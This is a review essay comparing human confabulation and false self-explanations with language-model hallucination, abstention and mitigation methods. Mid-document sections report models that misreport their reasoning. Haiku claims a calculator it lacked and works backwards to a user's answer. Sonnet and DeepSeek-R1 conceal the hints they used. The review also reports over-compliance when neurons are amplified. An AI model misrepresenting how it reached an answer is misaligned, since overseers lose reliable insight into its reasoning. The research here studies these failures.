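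The unchanged models wrongly declined about as often as they wrongly answered. If answering counts as saying yes, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.0 and their criterion was close to zero. So on average they erred because they were poor at distinguishing questions they should answer from those they should decline, not because they were generally too ready to answer. Amplifying either group of parts moved the criterion but left the total number of errors almost unchanged. A stronger correction would have prevented some made-up answers but caused about as many needless refusals.

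The names of the two groups are also misleading. Removing the "commitment-promoting" parts should make a model decline more often, but it made the models answer more. About 32% of decisions flipped towards answering and 3% towards declining. This happened because the dials select parts by how differently they treat answerable and unanswerable questions. A part that does nothing for answerable questions but pushes against answering unanswerable ones gets the "commitment" label. A part gets the "abstention" label if switching it off helps to separate the two kinds. Such a part seems to act more as a general push towards declining than as a detector of unanswerable questions.

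The better evidence that models fail to use the information they have comes from a small network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the circuit's contributions. Its choice of whether to answer was correct 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin. A similar network given randomly chosen parts did no better than the margin. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 32% to 13%. If half the questions should have been answered and half refused, as the other figures imply, these accuracies mean that made-up answers fell only from about 30% to 25%.

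Some of the network's skill was probably specific to its training questions, since its average gain fell from 12 to 7 percentage points on two new sets. On those sets, it still did better than the margin for every model, including two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters. *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B, where the signal for whether a question has an answer differs from the model's tendency to decline. These results don't cover wrong answers, such as a made-up birthday, to questions that do have an answer.

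### Neurons linked to hallucination

Others have looked for the source of made-up answers in single neurons, a model's smallest computing units. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, recorded how much each neuron contributed when six open models answered trivia questions correctly or incorrectly. They trained a classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one in a thousand.

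On trivia questions, the classifiers detected hallucinations with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", accuracy was between 72% and 97% for five of the models. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 43%, worse than the random neurons.

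Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As activity rose, the models generally accepted more false premises, such as the idea that cats have feathers. They also more often followed misleading text, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance and suggest that making up an answer is another way of giving users what they ask for. The link is plausible, but following a misleading document isn't always a fault, because a user may want answers based only on that document.

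The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, before developers trained them to follow instructions. This fits Kalai and Vempala's proof that a model can learn to invent facts without any reward for guessing. The finding doesn't show that the neurons already produced compliance, since a base model only continues text.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. Detection worked on all three sets of questions, though only weakly on one. But they used only questions that a model had answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, and leaving out the mixed cases makes errors easier to detect.

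The evidence that these particular neurons are special was weaker. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above .7 with at least one neuron outside the selected set. A method that uses as few neurons as possible will pick one from a group that behaves almost identically, and slightly different data could make it pick another. Roughly this happened when the selection was repeated on resampled data, and only some of the same neurons were chosen again. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

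Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% after switching off random neurons in the same layers. Cavus and colleagues treat this as support for a causal role because the drop was statistically significant. But one would expect removing the source of hallucinations to raise accuracy. Gemma may have declined to answer more often, which would lower its accuracy because the scoring counted every explicit refusal as wrong. Scoring wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether that happened.

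### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A better check can stop a made-up answer, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Kim and colleagues tried to separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors where the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then repeated the questions with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. They classified an error as a semantic illusion if any of these changes corrected it, and as a confabulation if the model was confident and none of them did.

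| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Uncertainty expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions asked only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One instruction also allowed "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most errors on this test involved knowledge the models could retrieve, but the test is generous. For a typical question with a semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of rewordings correctly and Llama only 13%, and some of those answers could be lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time would get at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts 40% of the time.

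The second row shows that the models would decline nearly all of the remaining questions under some version of the prompt. This doesn't show that they would decline reliably, because one expression of doubt was enough to move a question out of the confabulation column. It also doesn't show that they knew which facts they lacked, because the same instruction might have made them decline questions they could answer.

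The distinction does predict which remedies work. Seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. Signals from inside the model detected confabulations better than anything in the wording of its answers, which is consistent with results from Nguyen's and Gao's groups.

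Kim and colleagues link the word "confabulation" to memories that are absent or out of reach. But the psychiatrist in Schnider's clinic did have memories of seeing patients, and she mistakenly treated them as current. In that respect, she is more like a model that connects a real researcher with someone else's real paper than a model with nothing to draw on.

### Whose words were they?

People can also confuse what they imagined with what they saw or heard, and psychologists call the ability to tell these apart reality monitoring. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) similarly describes a made-up answer as a model's own completion presented as though evidence supported it. An external check can miss such answers when they are consistent. In a small test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Hintsanen used a check that measured whether answers stayed the same across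 repeats and rewordings and whether they shared words with the supplied text. When two sources conflicted, the check let through unsupported answers to seven of ten questions because the models chose one source and stuck to it.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human memory test for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In each trial, a model either received a pair of words and repeated the second, or received one word and made up its partner. The researchers then asked the model where the second word came from and how confident it was.

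When asked immediately, the models identified their own words every time. They sometimes failed on words they had been given, often because they had copied them wrongly. When asked only after a whole block of word pairs, the models correctly identified 76% of the given words but only 38% of their own.

By those figures, the models answered "given" for 76% of the given words and 62% of their own words. Much of their apparent skill therefore came from a habit of answering "given". Without feedback, most models could hardly tell the two sources apart. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of about 2. People in similar tests also tend to mistake imagined words for given ones, but they score well above chance.

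Telling the models whether each answer was right had mixed effects. With 20 trials, Llama 3.3 70B became slightly more accurate (d′ of 2.3) but was now more confident when wrong than when right. Gemma 3 12B began to give the opposite of the right answer more often than not. Across the models, feedback also led to more mistakes in copying the given words. The patients in Triviño and colleagues' trial did improve when they learned which of their answers were wrong, but they had nine training sessions, while the models got only brief verdicts within one conversation.

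The delay may not have tested the same thing in models as in people. A model can normally reread the whole conversation, so a wrong answer would show that it used the record badly, not that it forgot. But Ranjan and colleagues kept the software's default limit on input length. In the longer sessions, some models may have been unable to reread the earliest words because those words had dropped out of the input.

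Schnider reports that confabulating patients may later remember living through events they have only talked about. During a long task, a model that mistakes its own earlier guess for something the user said could likewise treat the guess as evidence. Tsui found that models correct an error more often when it is in a user's message than when it is in their own answer, which suggests that they do distinguish the two while the text is recent.

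### Comparing the steps

In both patients and models, something plausible comes up first, and whether it becomes an answer depends on a separate process.

| Step | Confabulating patients | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate arises | Usually a habit or real memory from another time | A likely continuation, such as a famous paper in the right field |
| Something should reject it | An early filter, then deliberate checking | Features and parts that favour declining |
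| The check fails | An irrelevant memory seems current or right | Familiarity overrides refusal, or the signals to decline are too weak |
| The answer has later effects | The patient may act on it or remember it as real | It stays in the conversation, and the model may lose track of its source |

The order of events is less similar than it appears in the table. In Schnider's account, the filter acts before the person recognises the memory. In Nguyen and colleagues' models, the signals to decline come near the end, after the push to answer has built up. That is closer to the Toronto group's late verification, the stage that Triviño and colleagues think their patients could still use. Haiku's mistaken familiarity with Karpathy is closer to an early, unjustified feeling of rightness. However, the comparison of "early" and "late" is loose, because layers in a model don't correspond to moments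 in a brain.

The causes also differ. The patients once had a working check, which an injury or illness damaged. Haiku's tendency to decline appeared only after developers trained it to act as an assistant, and the continuation about pickleball shows how it responds without the chat format. Its errors come from a check that was never complete. Researchers come closer to injuring that check when they strengthen "known answer" features to make Haiku invent a sport, but the error doesn't usually arise that way.

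Confidence is also a poor match between patients and models. Patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction, and some try to leave hospital for jobs they no longer have. A model can give a high confidence rating without any such feeling. In the delayed test by Ranjan and colleagues, the ratings depended far more on which model gave them than on whether the answer was right.

Patients and language models also make things up about different kinds of knowledge. Confabulation mainly affects patients' sense of their own past, present and future, while their knowledge of the wider world stays relatively intact. Language models have no such personal past, and most of their made-up answers in these experiments are about the wider world. Dalla Barba and La Corte also note that confabulating patients say "I don't know" to questions that almost anyone would fail, which is evidence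 against the idea that they simply fill every gap. One interview for such patients includes questions about what they did on 13 March 1985 and what the invented word "adikapo" means. A patient may wrongly believe that she is late for work and still recognise that she can't answer those questions, whereas models often answer questions of that kind when they should decline.

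## Do people and models invent reasons for their own behaviour in the same way?

Healthy people and language models both often give plausible but wrong reasons for what they have just done. These reasons tend to come from general knowledge of why people do such things, not from a record of what happened. But models learned much of that knowledge from human writing, so similar explanations are weak evidence of a shared process.

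### Stockings and faces

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

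Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour with widely shared theories about what causes what. In support, they reported that outsiders who had only read about a situation gave much the same reasons as the people who had experienced it.

The stocking experiment shows that position affected the group's choices, but not which shoppers it affected. About 25% would have chosen the pair on the right if position made no difference, so many of the shoppers who chose it may have been correct to deny its influence. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) write that nobody had built a research programme on the famous 1977 article, and that they had designed a new kind of experiment to change that.

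In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned afterwards. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike.

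The reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their other reasons. Some people mentioned a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, which can't have been their original reason. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Many of the reasons were too general to match with either face.

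Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary reasons are mostly invented too, since they sound so similar to the reasons people give after missing a swap. But a true reason can sound like an invented one. People who miss a swap also don't always adopt a new preference. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 62% of the responses from people who missed a swap were consistent with their initial preferences, and 20% implied a significant change.

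### The shovel and the chicken shed

Split-brain patients provide clearer cases, because the part of the brain that explains an action has no access to its cause. Surgeons have occasionally treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, no longer receives visual information from the right hemisphere after this surgery.

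Michael Gazzaniga, who studied split-brain patients for decades, describes the best-known case in Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence*. A patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. When he chose matching pictures, his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, picked a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had no information about the snow, and when asked why he had made these choices, he said that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

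In *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, Marinsek, Turner and colleagues (2014) describe a patient who stood up because experimenters had instructed his right hemisphere to stand. He said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. Unlike patients with memory confabulation, who mistake their past, he was explaining something he had done moments earlier.

Gazzaniga attributes the explanations to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, a process that makes a story out of whatever information reaches it.

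### Guessing a random light

If the interpreter invents patterns as well as reasons, the left hemisphere should also look for order in random events. George Wolford, Michael Miller and Gazzaniga tested this in 2000, using a task described in Roser and Gazzaniga's *Automatic Brains—Interpretive Minds* (2004). A light appeared at the top or bottom of a screen, more often in one place than the other. Each hemisphere guessed where the light would appear next by pressing a button with the hand it controls.

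The best strategy is to guess the more common place every time. People usually match frequencies instead, so if the light is at the top 75% of the time, they guess "top" about 75% of the time. When the order is random, matching lowers their accuracy:

always guessing the top: 75%

matching frequencies: 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

The left hemisphere guessed each place about as often as it came up, as healthy people do, while the right consistently chose the more common place. (Gazzaniga's article gives 50% for this kind of matching, which is too low.) Wolford and his colleagues concluded that the left hemisphere was searching for a rule.

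This is the most direct human evidence that invented explanations and false patterns have a common source, but the split-brain result comes from two patients. Only about ten such patients have ever had thorough testing. Wolford's team also found a similar contrast between patients with left-sided brain damage and patients with right-sided damage.

A later experiment weakens the link. In *Probability matching in the right hemisphere*, Miller and Valsangkar-Smyth (2005) asked one split-brain patient to guess which of two types of face would come next. The right hemisphere is better at processing faces, and this time it matched frequencies while the left guessed at random. So matching doesn't require the hemisphere that produces the spoken explanations, and may instead be done by whichever hemisphere is better at processing the material.

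Probability matching does not necessarily mean that someone is looking for a rule. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* reports that people who match when there is no pattern are more accurate when there is one, which is a good reason to think they are looking for one. But it also points out that probabilities in daily life tend to change, so it can be sensible to keep trying the less common option. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes matching mainly to such exploration and to the influence of recent outcomes.

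Marinsek and colleagues, who include Gazzaniga and Miller, propose a broader division of labour in which the left hemisphere forms hypotheses and the right rejects those that don't fit the evidence. They cite a study of patients who denied being paralysed, in which only those with right-hemisphere damage still overestimated their ability at a task they had just failed. Their proposal resembles the two-stage accounts of memory confabulation, in which a false idea arises and nothing rejects it. However, they also cite contrary findings, and they use "left" and "right" as shorthand for many smaller processes.

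### Carrying the one

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of its own arithmetic. Researchers at Anthropic traced how it added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another calculated from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

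Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such guidance. Ordinary training never compares the model's explanation with the method it used, so a false explanation can persist as long as it sounds right.

Haiku's explanation fits Nisbett and Wilson's account well, because an outsider would have guessed the same thing. But unlike the shoppers, who were explaining human behaviour, Haiku applied a theory about people to a model.

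The explanation was partly right, since Haiku did use the final digits. The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous. It can be a request for a method the listener can check, and the school method is a good answer to that. A person who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 might also explain it by adding up sevens.

### Working backwards from a hint

Models can also give false reasons in their chain of thought, before they answer. One problem required Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. In one reply, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the model.

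When the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, Haiku reasoned backwards from that answer. It gave the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The true value is about 0.76 in radians or 0.92 in degrees. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku changed its steps to reach the new one. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku could calculate, it reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

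The tracing could have missed a calculation. The experiment with different hints is stronger evidence because it also shows the effect in the written answers.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often reasoning models disclose that they have used a hint. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and examined the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off below 30%.

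Like the shoppers, the models left out something that had influenced them. But the hint was still in the conversation, where the model could reread it, while a split-brain patient's left hemisphere never received the information it needed. A model that leaves out a hint may therefore still have had access to the cause of its answer. The model may also not need written reasoning to copy an answer it has just been given. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found later in 2025 that when using a hint took several steps of work, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it.

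Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for false reasoning that models produce without a hint. They asked pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both and argued for it each time, for instance by citing different facts. This happened with 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. In Chen's study, however, the same Sonnet model didn't mention most of the hints it used, so no single figure describes how honest a model's reasoning is. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and the rates could be quite different for the best models of late 2026.

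### Injected thoughts

A report about one's own mind can be right by luck, or because it is a standard thing to say. A researcher can test whether a model's report depends on its internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In one case, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity for a comparison text. Lindsey then "injected" the concept of capital letters by adding the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation.

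The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before the injection had affected its text in a way that revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own words.

When a concept was injected at the best strength and the best place in the model, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named it about 20% of the time. Other Claude models did so less often. A 20% rate is low, but a model that was guessing would hardly ever name the right concept.

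An injection could also push a word into the answer without the model detecting anything unusual. To guard against this, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same ability, doesn't count a reply as a detection if it denies noticing an injected thought and then mentions the concept, or if it reports a thought about something unrelated.

Even a correct report can contain invented details. Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey could verify only that it had noticed an injection and identified the concept. Participants in the face experiment also mixed accurate and invented details, since some of their reasons came from their original choice and others from the photograph in their hand.

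Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the face experiment more closely. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before that reply, it said the word was intentional. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal activity, not just on whether the word made sense.

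People accepted most of the swapped faces without any intervention in their brains. But either face was a believable choice, while "bread" was obviously out of place, so this difference doesn't show that the model monitors its choices better than people do. A fairer comparison would replace the model's answer with one it had nearly given.

### Borrowed explanations

The addition case is good evidence of inheritance, since Haiku gave a human explanation for a method that people don't use. Convergence may explain why such explanations last. People seldom find out whether the reasons they gave were the real ones, and models aren't ordinarily trained on whether theirs were, so in both cases a reason that satisfies the listener is usually good enough.

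The remaining difference is why the explanation omits the true cause. In the split-brain patients, surgery had kept the information from reaching the hemisphere that speaks. The shoppers may never have been aware that position affected their choice. A model that leaves out a hint still has the hint in its context, and Lindsey's results suggest that models also have some unreliable access to their internal states. A single process is therefore unlikely to explain all of these cases.

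Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders could help measure a model's access to the causes of its answers. Researchers would vary something that affects the model's answers, then ask it for its reasons. They would also ask a second model, which sees only the question and answer, to guess those reasons. If the first model identifies the real cause no more often than the second, its explanations probably come from general knowledge. If it does better, it has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

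The guessing task would also work on language models. Researchers could show a model a random sequence in which one outcome is more common, ask it to predict each step, and then ask for its reasons. If the model predicted each outcome about as often as it appeared and cited a rule, they could suppress the internal features that represent that rule. If false patterns and invented reasons have a common source, both the predictions and the explanation should change.

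## Which ways of making people think again also work on models?

Asking for counterexamples and supplying good evidence can change people's minds and improve some language models' answers. Encouraging people to think harder has generally not worked well, although models often do better when they reason before answering. Several other methods mainly make people or models more cautious, which prevents some errors but also suppresses true answers.

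### Considering the opposite

In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies on whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it doesn't. Mixed evidence tends to drive the two sides further apart, because each finds faults in the study it dislikes. The psychologists prevented this by asking people to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study differently if its results had gone the other way. Telling people to be fair and unbiased didn't prevent it.

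People also tend not to look for evidence against their own guesses. In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from proposing 8, 10, 12, because that fits both the guess and the real rule. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong.

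Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a similar task to eight models, including three that they tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model played 80 games, with up to 45 guesses and 45 tests per game. They then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In the first, they told the model to pick a property of its last test and try the opposite. In the second, they asked it for two rules at once, one for sets called "DAX" and one for all the others, called "MED".

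| Games in which the model found the rule | Plain prompt | "Try the opposite" | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an overall improvement from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the models that reasoned before answering. The others wrote fewer than 25 tokens per turn, which left them little room to follow the instructions. In a second task, models had to work out which objects switch on a machine. The "try the opposite" instruction raised the success rate of reasoning models from 52% to 62% and left the others at about 44%.

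The two-rule version has a larger effect on people, typically raising the share whose first announced rule is right from about 20% to over 60%. The models' scoring was also more lenient, because a game counted as a success if any of the 45 guesses was right.

In this task, the prompts seem to make both people and models propose a larger share of tests that contradict their current guess. Wason's participants who were right first time had proposed 1.79 such tests for every test that fitted their guess, compared with 0.24 for the rest. The prompts raised this ratio in 18 of 22 comparisons with models. But a test that fits a guess can also prove it wrong if the real rule is narrower than the guess. The rules in this study were mostly broad, so the advice to look for contradictions suited them.

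Considering the opposite can also limit overconfidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models normally became 10 to 11 percentage points more confident of winning during a debate. When the prompt told them to consider why their opponent might win, their confidence rose only 3 points, from 67% to 70%. Two opponents can't both have a 70% chance of winning, so the prompt didn't correct the overconfidence the models started with.

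A request for counterarguments can also hint that the claim is wrong. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) asked Phi, Mistral and Llama models to support a claim in one version of a prompt and challenge it in another. The models often got one version right and the other wrong, which suggests that they were following the prompt's stance more than weighing the claim. Lord and his colleagues avoided this problem because their question didn't imply that either study was wrong. A prompt that asks for the best case on each side is probably safer than one that asks only for objections.

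### Reminders about accuracy

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have argued that people often share false news because they aren't thinking about whether it is true, not because they believe it. In a typical experiment, participants first judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline, then say which other headlines they would share. In 2022, Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 such experiments with 26,863 participants. Reminders to think about accuracy reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by 10% compared with the control groups (for example, from 30 to 27 out of every 100). An earlier replication by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues found a smaller effect than the original work.

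The reminder adds no information, so it can help only people who could already tell that a headline was doubtful. It also targets sharing rather than belief.

The closest method for models, telling them to answer only when sure, has had mixed results. The models Kim and colleagues tested expressed doubt more often when allowed to say "I don't know", but DeepSeek-V3 still invented birthdays when told to answer only if it knew.

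Such an instruction can work only as well as the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting hallucinations in four small open models. It scored each method by AUROC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 50%. The models' own stated confidence scored only 62% to 68% on question answering, and close to 50% on some other tasks.

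Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and its stated confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 65%. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, a cutoff strict enough to remove 25 of the wrong answers would also remove about 15 of the right ones. Losing those right answers may be acceptable in a hospital but not in brainstorming.

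Accuracy reminders for people and instructions to abstain for models have only partly similar effects. Reminders mainly reduce people's sharing of false headlines and have little effect on their sharing of true ones. An instruction to abstain raises a model's threshold for answering, so it withholds true answers as well as false ones.

### Thinking harder

People who score higher on tests of analytic thinking believe fewer conspiracy theories, but that doesn't show that encouraging analytic thinking changes what people believe. In *Analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*, Swami, Voracek and colleagues (2014) encouraged it indirectly, for example by having people unscramble sentences or read a difficult font, and reported that this reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

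*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies and found that most interventions were ineffective, but that encouraging analytic thinking was among the most effective. The finding about analytic thinking is based on four effects of 0.34 to 0.49 standard deviations, all from Swami and colleagues.

*No evidence that priming analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories* (Većkalov, Gligorić and Petrović, 2024) reports replications of the scrambled-sentence experiment with 302 people and the font experiment with 488. Neither method reduced conspiracy belief, but neither made people think more analytically either, so the replications don't show whether more analytic thinking would reduce it.

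In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook tested deliberation more directly. Participants first judged an explanation of an event under a strict time limit while holding something in memory, then judged it again with no limit. For well-known conspiracy theories, the extra time made no difference. For obscure ones, it helped people tell true explanations from false ones, but only if they began with a strong tendency either to believe conspiracy theories or to reject them. The improvement among believers is surprising, because deliberation could instead have helped them fit a new theory into what they already thought.

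Bago and colleagues point out that thinking longer can't supply knowledge a person lacks, such as how Princess Diana died. The same applies to a model that has to give a stranger's birthday.

A chain of thought makes a model do more work, unlike a difficult font. Reasoning raised the average success rate of three Qwen3 models on the number task from 21% to 32%, but the share of their tests that contradicted their current guess fell from about a third to a seventh. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped in some way other than by reducing confirmation bias. The models may have drawn better conclusions from the feedback.

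Reasoning can also lead a model to claim more. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. It also answered more questions correctly, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Reasoning doesn't inevitably lead to more false claims, though. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's responses with reasoning were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error when both models could search the web.

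### Waiting for more evidence

Some people reach firm conclusions on very little evidence, a habit psychologists call jumping to conclusions. The usual test uses two hidden jars, one with 85% red beads and 15% blue, and the other with the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one jar until the participant decides which jar it is. After one red bead, the chance that it is the mostly red jar is 85%, and after two it is 97%. If the jars are split 60/40 instead, two red beads raise the chance to only 69%. People with delusions are more likely than others to decide after one or two beads, even though there is no penalty for waiting.

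Steffen Moritz and colleagues developed a training programme to correct such habits. In one exercise, patients guess what a drawing shows as details gradually appear, and find that their early guesses are often wrong. In 2022, Danielle Penney and colleagues pooled about 40 studies of the programme. The programme reduced delusions, hallucinations and related symptoms by roughly half a standard deviation, but cognitive biases by less than a fifth, so it may help partly for reasons other than correcting biases. The patients had psychosis, so the result may not apply to most conspiracy believers.

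The nearest technique for models is to collect several answers before trusting one. Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The program asks the same question several times, then groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. With p as the share of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

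Suppose a model answers five times when asked in what year a bridge opened, and words every answer differently:

| Years in the five answers | Shares | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 every time | 1 | 0 |
| 1931 three times, 1928 once, 1934 once | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Five different years | 0.2 each | 1.61 |

Comparing exact wording would give 1.61 in all three cases. Grouping by meaning also has problems. In one example, Farquhar and colleagues' method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began, because the first doesn't imply the second.

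In tests of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy. At an AUROC of 79%, removing 25 of 50 wrong answers would also remove about 6 right ones, compared with 15 at an AUROC of 65%.

Its results on newer models are worse. Li and colleagues measured only 59% to 66% on question answering for four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Even perplexity, which uses the probabilities of the words in a single answer, did better on all four. Li and colleagues took five answers per question, compared with Farquhar and colleagues' ten, and used a different mix of questions, which may explain part of the drop.

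Semantic entropy also can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 58%. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. This makes the follow-on claims harder to detect, though they were almost four times as common.

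Two approaches often do better than semantic entropy, though no single method has replaced it. One is to train a classifier on the model's internal activity. One such classifier, SAPLMA, scored 74% to 81% on question answering in Li and colleagues' comparison. It had the advantage of learning from labelled answers to questions from the same datasets, and Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier became less accurate when the questions changed.

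The other approach is to consult a different model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty in 12 of 15 pairings. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines disagreement between models with the consistency of one model's repeated answers, and reports better results than from repeated answers alone. It also warns that models with similar training data may make the same errors.

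Asking a model the same question again is more like asking a person to guess twice than like waiting to see more beads. Each bead is new evidence about the jar, whereas another answer from the same model is evidence only about what the model tends to produce. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that the average of two guesses by one person was more accurate than either guess, but that adding a guess from someone else helped much more.

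### Giving people evidence and models sources

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, lasting about eight minutes on average. The control group chatted with GPT-4 Turbo about a neutral topic.

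On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment (1.15 standard deviations) and 12.3 points more in the second (0.79). In the first experiment, 27% of treated believers ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect lasted at least two months.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people hold conspiracy theories mainly to meet psychological needs. Motives may still matter, since the effect was only about 6 points among those who rated the theory as most important to them. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI and institutions more, which fits Gershman's account of how trust in a source limits how much its evidence can change beliefs.

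Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues also worked when people thought the AI was a human. A separate group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots are persuasive despite people knowing they are AI.

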